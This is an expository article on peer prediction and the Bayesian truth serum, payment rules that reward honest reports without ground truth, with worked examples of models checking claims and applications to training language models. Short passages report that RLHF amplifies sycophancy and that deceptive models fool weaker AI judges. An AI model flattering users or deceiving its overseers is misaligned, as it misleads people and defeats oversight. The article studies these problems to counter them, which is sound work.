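# Peer Prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum for Eliciting Unverifiable Reports from AI Systems

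## Rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for getting honest answers from people or AI systems when the questioner can't check them. The rules score each answer by comparing it with other respondents' answers to the same question. Economists and computer scientists developed the first of these rules in the early 2000s for product reviews and opinion surveys. The best known, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks respondents to predict how others will answer. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same rules to large language models, to grade what the models write and to train them.

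An employer who wants a forecaster's real opinion about tomorrow's rain can set a payment rule today and pay once the weather is known. This method fails for many questions, and *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists several reasons. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The outcome may be private, as when only a machine's owner knows how often it breaks down. The report may determine the outcome, as when an admissions officer with a veto can make the decision agree with her low rating. The outcome may also arrive too late to motivate anyone now. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) adds truths that can be observed only at a high cost.

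Answers from AI systems can be hard to check for the same reasons. A computer could check a model's claim that a long informal proof has no gaps, but only after someone translates the proof into a formal language. A model's review of a novel has no correct answer. And when a model explains why it gave an answer, nobody has a record of its real reasons to compare with the explanation.

### Paying a forecaster when the outcome does arrive

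The theory begins with the easy case, in which the outcome can be checked. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces probability p. Her score depends on p and on whether the event happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if announcing p = q maximizes her expected score, calculated using q, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives her a lower expected score.

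The most obvious payment fails this test. Let the employer pay the forecaster whatever probability she put on the thing that happened. If her real belief is 0.7, she expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.4p, and that keeps rising until p reaches 1. She does best by claiming certainty. Two classical rules avoid the problem:

- The logarithmic rule pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not.
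- The quadratic rule, or Brier score, pays 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not.

The proof needs one line for each. Weight the two payments by the forecaster's real probabilities, q and 1 − q, and rearrange:

Expected quadratic score = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

Expected logarithmic score = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) − D

The forecaster's announcement, p, affects only the last term in each line. In the quadratic rule, this term is a squared distance between announcement and belief. In the logarithmic rule, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both penalties are zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected quadratic score of 0.58 for announcing 0.7 and 0.50 for announcing 0.9. The expected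 logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are −0.61 and −0.76.

The quadratic payment never drops below −1, but the logarithmic payment has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens takes an infinite loss. Either rule stays strictly proper when a constant is added to it or when it is multiplied by a positive number. Miller and colleagues use this to make the payments large enough to cover a rater's effort.

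Strictness matters because a rule that is proper but not strictly proper can pay a forecaster as much for a misreport as for her true belief. One such rule, as Gneiting and Raftery classify it, pays 1 whenever the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. A forecaster who believes that an outcome has probability 0.7 expects the same payment from announcing 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Proper scoring rules come largely out of weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score in 1950, the logarithmic score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

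### Another respondent in place of the outcome

Without an outcome, the employer can't apply the scoring rule. Peer prediction uses somebody else's answer in place of the outcome. This works only if the other answer contains some information about the truth, and the theory has a few terms for describing when it does.

An agent is a person or system that answers the question. Its private signal is what it has observed or concluded, which no one else can see. Its report is what it tells the questioner, which may differ from its signal. A peer is another agent answering the same question, whose report is used to score the first agent's. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, define a mechanism as a set of permitted reports and a rule that determines each agent's reward from all the agents'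 reports. A strategy is an agent's rule for turning its signal into a report, possibly with some randomness. Honesty is the strategy of reporting the signal unchanged.

Three further terms describe what agents believe and how they respond to one another.

The common prior assumption is that all agents start from the same probabilities over answers and signals. Two agents who then receive the same signal have the same beliefs. "Belief" here means only the probabilities an agent acts on.

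An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can expect to gain by deviating alone. It is truthful if every agent reports honestly. Miller and colleagues observe that if nobody is paid, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of answering, because no agent has a reason to prefer one answer to another. They therefore want payments that make the truthful equilibrium strict, a property that is also useful in scoring rules, so that an agent who expects its peers to be honest does strictly worse by lying.

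Such a payment is possible when one agent's signal is stochastically relevant to a peer's, meaning that different values of the first lead to different beliefs about the second. For example, a diner who had a bad meal should think it somewhat more likely than before that the next diner will have one too. If she could learn nothing about other diners' meals from her own, comparing her report with theirs could not separate an honest report from a false one. Miller and colleagues prove that the condition fails only by coincidence, provided that different product qualities produce different patterns of signals.

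All these definitions concern expected payments, so they assume that agents care about their average payment. Real payment schemes often break this assumption, for instance by giving a bonus only to the top scorers. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore require honest reporting to improve the whole distribution of scores, so that anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones would choose it. They find that no existing mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions.

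### A claim and several models that check it

The calculations from here on use one small example. A claim is true with probability 0.8. Several models check it separately, and each sees either "yes" or "no". A model sees "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Every model knows these figures, which form the common prior, but sees only the result of its own check.

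Take two of the models. Given that the claim is true, or given that it is false, their checks err independently, so the probabilities multiply within each case:

- both see "yes": 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.512 + 0.018 = 0.53
- the first sees "yes", the second "no": 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.128 + 0.042 = 0.17
- both see "no": 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.032 + 0.098 = 0.13

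| | Peer sees "yes" | Peer sees "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model sees "yes" | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| First model sees "no" | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Dividing each joint probability by its row total gives the probability of the peer's signal given the model's own. If a model saw "yes", the probability that its peer also saw "yes" is 0.53/0.70 = 0.757. If the model saw "no", the probability that its peer saw "yes" is 0.17/0.30 = 0.567. These probabilities differ, so the signals are stochastically relevant.

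Both numbers are also above one half, which rules out the simplest scheme, paying models for agreeing. Suppose the payment is 1 for a match and the peer is honest. A model that saw "no" expects 0.433 from saying "no" and 0.567 from saying "yes", so it does better by hiding what it saw. Every model that sees "no" has the same incentive, so paying for agreement pushes them all towards "yes", and the questioner learns nothing. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. Kong and Schoenebeck count getting honest reports from agents who think they are in the minority as one of the field's two main difficulties. The other is rewarding effort without also rewarding agents who collude on random or identical answers.

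In this example, an honest "no" reports the result of the model's check, even though the model's best guess is still that the claim is true. True claims are so common to begin with that, after seeing "no", the model should still assign a probability of 0.16/0.30 = 0.533 to the claim being true. The model is supposed to report the check result, which is the new information it has to offer. A questioner who collects enough of these results can work out whether the claim is true.

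A peer's report is an imperfect stand-in for the truth. The model gives the claim probability 0.914 after seeing "yes" and 0.533 after seeing "no", a gap of 0.381. The gap in its probability that the peer sees "yes" is only half as large, 0.190, because a peer's chance of seeing "yes" rises by only 0.5 (from 0.3 to 0.8) when the claim is true rather than false. If peers saw "yes" equally often in both cases, this second gap would be zero and comparing reports with theirs would be worthless. The comparison also relies on the independence assumption. Two models that learned from the same text may share mistakes, and their agreement can then reflect the mistake more than the claim.

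### Why language models bring the problem back

When there is no answer key, a person or another model usually judges the answers, and that judge can be weaker than the model it judges. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that language models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, isolated the effect of the judge's strength. They drew four answers per problem from small open-weight models and let a checker overrule the majority answer. Using a stronger model as the checker raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points on three sets of mathematics and science problems. When each small model checked its own answers under the same prompt and decision rule, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3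 and 2.2 points. These were small models on problems with known solutions, so the figures will not carry over to frontier models, but the difficulty will, because there is no stronger model to check the strongest one available.

Training on approval creates a second difficulty. Developers commonly fit a reward model to human preferences between answers and then train the language model to score well on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to favour instead of the one it would otherwise give. On questions where the user holds a false belief, light training pressure makes the model endorse the belief more often if answers that endorse it get a higher average reward than answers that correct it. This gap arises when the people who compare answers prefer agreement, and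 such gaps were common in the paper's experiments.

Peer prediction looks attractive here because it relies neither on a strong judge nor on anyone's approval. It is less obvious whether the concepts of signals and priors fit a language model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treat many answers sampled from one model, to one prompt, as the agents. This makes a common prior easy to justify, since every sample comes from the same weights and prompt. For stochastic relevance, they argue that a model cannot tell in a single pass how often it would give each answer, so one sampled answer is evidence about the others. Their boldest assumption is that each sample behaves like a strategic agent with beliefs about the other samples. In support, they cite evidence that transformers can do Bayesian inference after being trained for it,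 but this falls well short of showing that an ordinary chat model does so unprompted.

Qiu and colleagues use separate models as agents, and they call it unrealistic to assume that all agents share a prior, since developers may train different models on different data. In both arrangements, an honest report can still be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their signals come from the model's own belief, so this kind of reward can at most help with what alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows.

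### From product reviews to language models

The field began with two papers. Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser circulated the manuscript that gave peer prediction its name that same year and published it in *Management Science* in 2005. Prelec's mechanism doesn't require the common prior as an input, as theirs does, but respondents must predict the others' answers as well as give their own, and its guarantee holds only for a very large population. In 2012 Witkowski and Parkes adapted the serum to small groups, for questions with two possible answers.

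Dasgupta and Ghosh took another approach in 2013. Their mechanism asks each agent many similar questions and measures how the agent's answers correlate with a peer's. By 2016 researchers had turned to the equilibria in which nobody tells the truth. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposed penalizing agents when they all give the same answer, and Kong and Schoenebeck reinterpreted the older mechanisms as ways of rewarding shared information.

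All of this work dealt with multiple-choice answers or plain numbers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to written reviews by having a language model predict one review from another. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applied peer prediction to the models themselves, with several models assessing another's answers and earning rewards based on one another's assessments. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues used this approach to evaluate and train models of very different sizes. In August of that year, Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's serum itself as the training reward, to their knowledge for the first time, to reduce sycophancy.

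## Paying a report for how well it predicts another report

The simplest way to use a peer's report is to pay for matching it, a rule called output agreement. In the claim-checking example, this rule gives a model that saw "no" a reason to say "yes".

Output agreement rewards honesty only if each agent thinks its own signal is also the peer's most likely signal. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) calls such beliefs self-dominating. The condition fails for anyone who knows her signal is in the minority. Two people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment do have self-dominating beliefs, so output agreement works for them even if they start from different priors.

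This payment can fail even where the condition seems to hold. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who form a graded impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low". Each impression is the sum of a component that all graders share and a personal error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a teacher tells the graders to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but she gives a peer slightly less than an even chance of being above the threshold, so "low" pays better. If the graders just above the threshold switch to "low", the threshold in effect rises, perhaps to 0.13, and the same reasoning applies there. Eventually everyone says "low". Graders have no reason to abandon a threshold of exactly 0, but any other finite threshold, however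 close to 0, will drift further away.

### Turning a report into a forecast

The mechanism that Miller and colleagues proposed also compares two reports, but it pays for prediction instead of agreement. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent privately reports its signal.
2. The mechanism picks another agent as the peer.
3. The mechanism treats the first agent's report as true and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible report from the peer is. A report of "yes" becomes a forecast of 0.757 that the peer will say "yes". A report of "no" becomes a forecast of 0.567.
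4. The mechanism scores this forecast against the peer's actual report, using a strictly proper scoring rule, and pays the agent its score.

The agent never has to state a probability. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of academic peer review, in which reviewers say only "accept" or "reject" and the scoring function computes the Bayesian update for them.

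With the logarithmic rule, the payments in the example are:

| | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports "yes" | ln 0.757 = −0.278 | ln 0.243 = −1.415 |
| Model reports "no" | ln 0.567 = −0.568 | ln 0.433 = −0.836 |

All four numbers are negative, but the designer can add a constant to make them positive.

To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, let g(·|s) be the distribution of the peer's signal when the agent's own signal is s, and suppose the peer reports honestly. An agent with signal s then believes that the peer's report follows g(·|s). If the agent reports a, the mechanism scores it on the forecast g(·|a). Under a strictly proper rule, the agent's expected score is highest when the forecast equals its belief, which happens when it reports s. By stochastic relevance, every other report produces a different forecast and so has a strictly lower expected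 score. The same argument applies to every agent, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

In the example, the expected scores come out as follows:

| | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw "yes" | −0.554 | −0.633 |
| Model saw "no" | −0.684 | −0.771 |

For instance, a model that saw "no" and says so expects 0.567 × (−0.568) + 0.433 × (−0.836) = −0.684.

Under the new payments, reporting "yes" instead of "no" gains a model 0.290 if its peer reports "yes" and loses it 0.579 if the peer reports "no". "Yes" is therefore the better report when the model assigns a probability above 0.666 to its peer reporting "yes". That probability is either 0.567 or 0.757, depending on the model's signal, so each signal leads to a different report. Under output agreement the threshold is 0.5, which is below both probabilities, so "yes" is the better report for either signal.

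Honesty is not the only equilibrium, since agents can also settle on one answer whatever they see.

The incentive to do the check is weak in this example. If its peer is honest, a model that skips the check and always says "yes" has an expected score of −0.619, while one that checks and reports honestly has an expected score of −0.593, only 0.026 more. Scaling up the scores can make the check worthwhile, but here the multiplier has to be more than 38 times the cost of a check, which makes the gap between the best and worst payments about 44 times that cost. Scaling can also outweigh a conflict of interest if the designer has an upper limit for what the agent would gain from a false report.

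### What the mechanism has to know

Step 3 requires the prior and the probability of each signal in each state of the world. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past ratings. A website could group its products by the share of favourable ratings they received and treat each group as a state of the world. The proportion of products in each group gives the prior, and the share of favourable ratings in that group gives the probability of a favourable signal.

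The estimates can be wrong. Suppose the mechanism sets its payments for a 0.8 chance that the claim is true, but the models start from 0.95. A model that sees "no" then expects its peer to say "yes" with probability 0.722. This is above the dividing line of 0.666, so the model lies and reports "yes", which has an expected payment of −0.594, compared with −0.643 for "no". However, if the error rates of the checks are unchanged, the same payments keep the models honest for any shared prior between about 0.51 and 0.90.

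Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, show that this tolerance is general. Any rule that pays based on an agent's answer and a peer's answer divides the possible beliefs about the peer into regions, one for each report. Agents are honest as long as each signal leaves them with a belief in the matching region, and they need not agree with one another or with the mechanism about the exact probabilities. With two possible answers, the regions are the two sides of a dividing line. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, however, cite earlier results that payments can withstand only small variations in beliefs, and that even this can require vastly higher rewards. The example is favourable because its two beliefs are 0.19 apart, and closer beliefs would leave less room for error.

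Agents may also know something relevant that the mechanism doesn't collect. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on an interdisciplinary review panel who has her own opinion of a proposal and some idea of what the computer scientists will think. If she can report only her opinion, the mechanism's forecast leaves out what she knows about the computer scientists. She may then misreport her opinion to bring the forecast closer to what she expects. Asking her to rate the proposal from each discipline's point of view would remove this motive. For agents whose priors differ from the mechanism's, Miller and colleagues suggest collecting those priors as well, preferably before the agents see what they will judge.

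### Paying more for rarer answers

The Peer Truth Serum needs much less information. Jurca and Faltings gave its basic payment in 2011, and Faltings and colleagues later developed the theory under its present name. The mechanism publishes a distribution R over the possible answers, usually the shares that earlier respondents gave. If an agent's report r matches its peer's, the agent earns

C / R(r)

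where C is a positive constant. If the reports differ, the agent earns nothing. A match on an answer that 10 percent of earlier respondents gave is therefore worth five times as much as a match on an answer that half of them gave. Mytsyk and colleagues have tried this payment as a reward for fine-tuning a language model.

Suppose that R equals the prior in the example, 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", and that C is 1. A match on "yes" then pays 1.43 and a match on "no" pays 3.33. If the peer is honest, the expected payments are:

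| | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw "yes" | 0.757 / 0.70 = 1.08 | 0.243 / 0.30 = 0.81 |
| Model saw "no" | 0.567 / 0.70 = 0.81 | 0.433 / 0.30 = 1.44 |

When a model has seen "no", its peer is still more likely to report "yes", but the payment for matching on "no" is large enough that reporting "no" has the higher expected payment. For a model that skips the check, the expected payment is exactly 1 for either report. The designer can subtract 1 from every payment so that the expected payment is zero for agents that have only the public distribution.

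The serum relies on the self-predicting condition. Write Pr(x) for the prior probability that a peer sees x, and Pr(x|o) for the same probability after the agent has seen o. The condition is

Pr(o|o) / Pr(o) > Pr(x|o) / Pr(x) for every other answer x.

Seeing an answer must raise an agent's probability that a peer sees it too by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. The answer doesn't have to become the most likely one, so the condition can hold for agents in a minority. With only two answers, it holds whenever seeing an answer makes an agent think a peer is more likely to see it too.

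With three answers, it can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose models check proofs, half of which are broken. On a broken proof, a model sees a severe error with probability 0.5, a minor error with probability 0.3 and no error with probability 0.2. On a sound proof, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.8. A minor error is more likely on a broken proof, so a model that sees one should raise its probability that a peer sees a severe error from 0.26 to 0.32, a factor of 1.23. Its probability that a peer sees a minor error rises only from 0.24 to 0.255, a factor of 1.06. Under the Peer Truth Serum, the model therefore gets a higher expected score by reporting a severe error. The mechanism of Miller and colleagues would still reward honesty, since the three signals lead to three different forecasts, but whoever runs it would need to know all of these probabilities.

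The other requirement is that R be close to the agents' prior. With two answers, a model does better by reporting "yes" if it thinks the probability of its peer saying "yes" is higher than the public share of "yes" in R. In the example, honesty is therefore the best strategy when that share is between 0.567 and 0.757. Below this range, every model does best by saying "yes" whatever it saw, and above it by saying "no". Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, describe the same three cases for two-answer questions in general.

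In an opinion poll, false reports can correct the inaccurate published shares that cause them. If the published share of "yes" is too low, the agents all report "yes", which raises the share until honest reporting is again the best strategy. Jurca and Faltings call such reporting helpful, and they prove that the published shares can converge to the true distribution of opinions. This takes longer than an honest poll would, because agents learn about others' opinions only from the rounds in which people answer honestly. Faltings and colleagues add the condition that, for each answer, the agents' prior must lie on the same side of the published share as the true share does. If it lies on the other side, the agents' false reports move the published share away from the truth.

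Radanovic and Faltings shorten the dishonest phases by trying different distributions R on successive groups of agents. They use disagreement as the sign of honesty, because when the payments push everyone towards one answer, only agents who answer at random still disagree. The mechanism therefore gradually favours the distributions that produce the most disagreement. The expected number of dishonest reports then grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, and they prove that no mechanism can achieve slower growth if it collects only answers and has as little information about beliefs.

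Some practical evidence also supports the Peer Truth Serum. Faltings and colleagues ran a public forecasting site, Swissnoise, with questions such as whether Scotland would become independent. They randomly assigned users to the serum or to a conventional prediction market. The two produced about equally accurate forecasts, although only the market's payments depended on the outcomes.

### Why answers alone are not enough

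Both mechanisms depend on something about the agents' prior. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is unavoidable when agents submit only an answer and payments depend only on that answer, a peer's answer and the public record of earlier answers. No such payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every possible prior.

Their proof constructs two agents who see different things but end up with the same beliefs. In the simplest version, each agent has a Dirichlet prior, a standard kind of prior that acts like a count of imaginary past observations. The first agent starts with two imaginary "yes" observations and two "no", and then sees "yes". The second starts with three "yes" and one "no", and then sees "no". Both now have three "yes" and two "no", so both give an honest peer a 3/5 chance of saying "yes". Since they also face the same payments, any given report has the same expected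 payment for both. If "yes" pays strictly more in expectation, the second agent lies, and if "no" does, the first agent lies.

The theorem doesn't rule out a flat fee, but only because honesty is not a strict equilibrium under it. Restricting beliefs to self-predicting ones doesn't help either, since both agents in the example satisfy that condition. Output agreement, the Peer Truth Serum and the mechanism of Miller and colleagues therefore each work for some beliefs and fail for others. Frongillo and Witkowski show that output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum's payment are each the only rule that works for the whole range of beliefs it covers, apart from rescaling and adding amounts that the agent's own report can't affect. A designer who changes either rule to cover other beliefs therefore has to give up some that it already covers.

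*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014) establishes a related limit. Without restrictions on how the agents' information is structured, no output agreement mechanism can obtain answers based on anything finer than common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Private signals are finer than that, so to pay for them, a designer has to know something about the agents' beliefs or collect more than their answers.

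## The Bayesian truth serum

In Prelec's serum, each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of all respondents will give each possible answer. These predictions provide information that the scoring would otherwise need from the prior.

The serum gives a high score to an answer that is more common than respondents predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, call such answers "surprisingly common", though they can still be rare. If 10 percent of people admit to cheating on their taxes and the typical prediction was 5 percent, "yes" earns a good score and "no" a slightly negative one, whereas a rule that rewarded agreement would favour "no".

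### The score

For each answer k, let A(k) be the share of respondents who gave it, and let G(k) be the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (The logarithm of a geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms.) A respondent who answers k, and who predicts a share y(j) for each answer j, receives

Score = ln( A(k) / G(k) ) + α × Σⱼ A(j) ln( y(j) / A(j) )

The first term is the information score, which is positive if the respondent's answer was more common than predicted and negative if it was less common. The sum in the second term is the prediction score, and α is a positive weight that the designer chooses. The prediction score equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the predicted ones, so it is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. This score works like the logarithmic rule for weather forecasts, so respondents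 do best by stating what they really expect.

When α is 1, the scores sum to zero, so paying them out only moves money between respondents. The average information score across respondents is Σⱼ A(j) ln( A(j) / G(j) ). The average of ln y(j) is ln G(j), by the definition of a geometric mean, so the average prediction score is Σⱼ A(j) ln( G(j) / A(j) ), which is the negative of the average information score.

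### Why honest respondents expect to score well

Weaver and Prelec explain the idea with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Each person's own conduct is some evidence about everyone else's, so people who have exaggerated ("rule benders") will tend to think the practice is more common than people who haven't ("sticklers") do. A rule bender can infer that sticklers will predict fewer rule benders than she does, so the average prediction should be lower than hers. Since her own prediction is her best estimate of the real share, she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. A stickler can reason the same way about "no", and neither has to believe that most people are like her.

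The models that check a claim are in the same position. A model that saw "no" expects 43.3 percent of the others to say "no", but it expects the average prediction for "no" to be only about 32.5 percent, because the models that saw "yes" will predict 24.3 percent. It expects 56.7 percent of the others to say "yes", against an average prediction of about 67.5 percent, so it expects "yes" to be both the majority answer and surprisingly uncommon.

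Those figures are ordinary averages, but the serum uses logarithms, so its scores need a separate calculation. Suppose a very large number of models all report honestly. Each then predicts a "yes" share of 0.757 or 0.567, depending on what it saw.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "yes" | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean prediction for "yes" | 0.7145 | 0.6181 |
| Information score for "yes" | +0.113 | −0.723 |
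| Actual share of "no" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean prediction for "no" | 0.2727 | 0.3642 |
| Information score for "no" | −0.310 | +0.653 |

Given that a model saw "no", the claim has a 0.533 probability of being true. The model's expected information score is 0.533 × (−0.310) + 0.467 × 0.653 = +0.14 for honestly reporting "no" and 0.533 × 0.113 + 0.467 × (−0.723) = −0.28 for reporting "yes". Given that it saw "yes", the probability is 0.914, and its expected score is +0.04 for honestly reporting "yes" and −0.23 for reporting "no".

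A model therefore gains 0.42 or 0.27 from honesty, depending on what it saw. With the logarithmic payments of Miller and colleagues, the same two gains were about 0.09 and 0.08. Those payments compare a report with that of one unreliable peer, while the truth serum uses the answers of a very large population, which show whether the claim is true.

### The proof, and what it assumes

The proof works by finding a proper scoring rule inside the information score. Write w for the actual state of the world, for instance "the claim is true", and Pr(w|j,k) for the probability that someone who knew two signals, j and k, would give to it. If the population is very large and everyone else is honest, A(k) equals Pr(k|w), the chance of seeing k in the actual state. Everyone who saw j predicts a share of Pr(k|j) for answer k. Bayes' rule, together with the independence of signals within each state, gives

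ln( Pr(k|w) / Pr(k|j) ) = ln Pr(w|j,k) + terms that do not depend on k

The information score for answer k is the average of the left side over all respondents' signals j. Apart from terms the respondent can't influence, it is therefore the average of ln Pr(w|j,k), the logarithmic score for a forecast of the state. By choosing k, a respondent in effect chooses one such forecast for each signal a random peer might have. If the respondent saw s, its belief given a peer's signal j is Pr(w|j,s). The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so the best choice is k = s, provided different signals lead to different beliefs about the state.

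If a model saw "no", reporting "no" amounts to forecasting that the claim is true with probability 0.753 if its peer saw "yes" and 0.246 if its peer saw "no", which is exactly what it would believe in each case. Reporting "yes" would change the forecasts to 0.966 and 0.753, both of which are too high.

The respondents must still share a prior, which implies that everyone who gives the same answer makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec concede that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. Respondents can also settle on an equilibrium other than truth-telling, for example by all swapping "yes" and "no" or all giving the same answer.

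The proof also needs a large population, because it treats the share of each answer as equal to its probability in the actual state. In a small group that share is noisy. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of their 2012 paper) gives an example with three agents in which lying has a higher expected score than honesty. The state is good with probability 0.7, and an agent sees "high" with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. Under Prelec's rule for finite groups, an agent that saw "high" has an expected score of −0.450 for reporting honestly and +0.298 for reporting "low".

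The trouble comes from a correction that keeps the rule from taking the logarithm of zero. With three agents, each comparison uses the answer of only one other agent, and the correction turns that answer into a share of either one third or two thirds. Even when that agent says "high", the rule counts "low" as having a share of one third. That agent predicted a share of only 0.236 for "low", so "low" looks surprisingly common when nobody has said it. This example contradicts Weaver and Prelec's claim that honesty is optimal in expectation even for very small groups. The number of agents needed to make honesty optimal depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know.

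### A version for three agents

Witkowski and Parkes repair the serum for questions with two possible answers. Their Robust Bayesian Truth Serum collects the same two reports and works with any group of three or more. To score an agent, the mechanism uses one other agent's prediction and a third agent's answer:

1. It takes the second agent's prediction, y, of the share of "yes".
2. It moves this prediction up by δ if the first agent answered "yes", and down by δ if the first agent answered "no". The step δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y, so the result stays between 0 and 1. Witkowski and Parkes call this result a "shadow" forecast.
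3. It scores the shadow forecast against the third agent's answer with the quadratic rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A forecast f earns 2f − f² if the third agent said "yes" and 1 − f² otherwise.
4. It scores the first agent's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores.

The first agent's answer thus decides only whether the shadow forecast goes up or down. Since the quadratic penalty is a squared distance, the agent does best when the shadow forecast is as close as possible to its belief. This isn't true of the logarithmic rule, whose penalty depends on more than distance.

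The second agent's honest prediction is based only on its own signal. If the first agent knew both that signal and its own, its belief would be above the prediction when its own signal was "yes" and below it when its own signal was "no". Moving the prediction in the direction of the first agent's honest report (up for "yes", down for "no") therefore always brings it closer to that belief than moving it the same distance the other way.

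Suppose that one of the claim-checking models saw "no" and the second model saw "yes". The second model predicts 0.757, so the shadow forecast is either 1 or 0.514. With both signals in hand, the first model would give the third a 0.676 chance of saying "yes". This is closer to 0.514, the forecast that results from an honest "no". Averaged over what the second model might have seen, the expected information scores are:

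| | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw "yes" | 0.757 | 0.692 |
| Model saw "no" | 0.719 | 0.567 |

In the three-agent case where Prelec's rule failed, the robust version gives an agent that saw "high" an expected information score of 0.79 for honesty and 0.664 for lying. An agent's total score always lies between 0 and 2, so no agent owes money, whereas scores under the original serum have no lower limit. A pollster can also score respondents in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers immediately.

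*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the method to three or more answers. An agent whose answer matches its peer's earns 1 divided by the share that the peer predicted for that answer. The Peer Truth Serum uses the same formula, but with the published distribution in place of the peer's prediction. The agent also earns a payment for its own prediction, set by a proper scoring rule.

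If the peer is honest, an agent that saw s and reports x expects an information score of Pr(x|s) / Pr(x|x). This score is 1 when the report is truthful (x = s) and below 1 for every lie if the self-predicting condition holds.

The new payment also fails in the proof-checking example, which violates this condition. A model that sees a severe error assigns a probability of 0.295 to its peer seeing a minor one, while a model that sees a minor error assigns only 0.255. The first model can therefore report "minor" and expect a payment of 0.295 / 0.255 = 1.16. The Peer Truth Serum rewarded the opposite lie.

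Rules of this type need some such condition. Radanovic and Faltings prove that, with three or more answers, no mechanism that scores the answer and the prediction independently makes honesty an equilibrium for all beliefs. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) presents a later mechanism that works for small groups without extra conditions on how agents update their beliefs. It can also handle continuous answers, such as measurements, if the prior is smooth enough.

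### Picking an answer instead of paying for one

The serum's scores also indicate who is right. If everyone is honest and α is 1, the total score of a respondent who saw s equals ln Pr(w|s), where w is the actual state, plus a term that is the same for everyone. The respondents who gave the actual state the highest probability therefore score highest. If the claim is true, models that saw "yes" receive +0.11 in total and models that saw "no" receive −0.43. If it is false, the totals are −1.19 and +0.51, respectively. The questioner can therefore tell whether the claim is true by checking which group scored higher.

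Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned this idea into a voting rule called "surprisingly popular". The rule also collects answers and predictions, but it doesn't pay respondents. It selects the answer that gets more votes than respondents predict on average. It can combine the votes of several language models.

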